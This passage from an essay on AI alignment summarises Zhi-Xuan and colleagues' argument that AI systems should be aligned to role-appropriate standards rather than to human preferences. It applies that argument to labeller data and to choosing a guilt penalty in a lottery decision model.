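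### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human preferences should not be the target of AI alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, in ways that depend on the situation. Preferences also adapt to bad circumstances, such as oppression or addiction. Rational choice theory provides a test of whether someone's preferences are consistent, but not of whether they are acceptable.

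They think the usual training of language models already reflects this. People who label answers as harmless or helpful are mostly judging them against a standard, not reporting what they would personally enjoy, so their labels are evidence about that standard. If most labellers fail to notice some kind of discrimination, the right response is to improve the evidence, perhaps by asking the people who face that discrimination, and not to teach the AI system to overlook it too.

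The same would apply to a guilt weight. Happiness ratings are evidence of how much responsibility matters to the person who decides, but they don't include the view of the partner, who bears the loss. Researchers could ask partners which lotteries they would want someone to accept for them. If most wanted every lottery that was better on average, a designer would have a good reason to use a smaller guilt penalty than the deciders' ratings suggest.

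Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that suit an AI system's role and are negotiated by the people affected. They don't reject numerical rewards in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can readily trade one value against another. A small lottery may well be such a task. For a general-purpose assistant, they describe some good qualities, such as respecting the user's values and refusing to harm others, but leave the final standard for society to decide. A designer who built a reward function on that standard would still have to choose numbers for it, and people who agree that an assistant should avoid harming others could disagree about how much of the user's money it should give up to do so.
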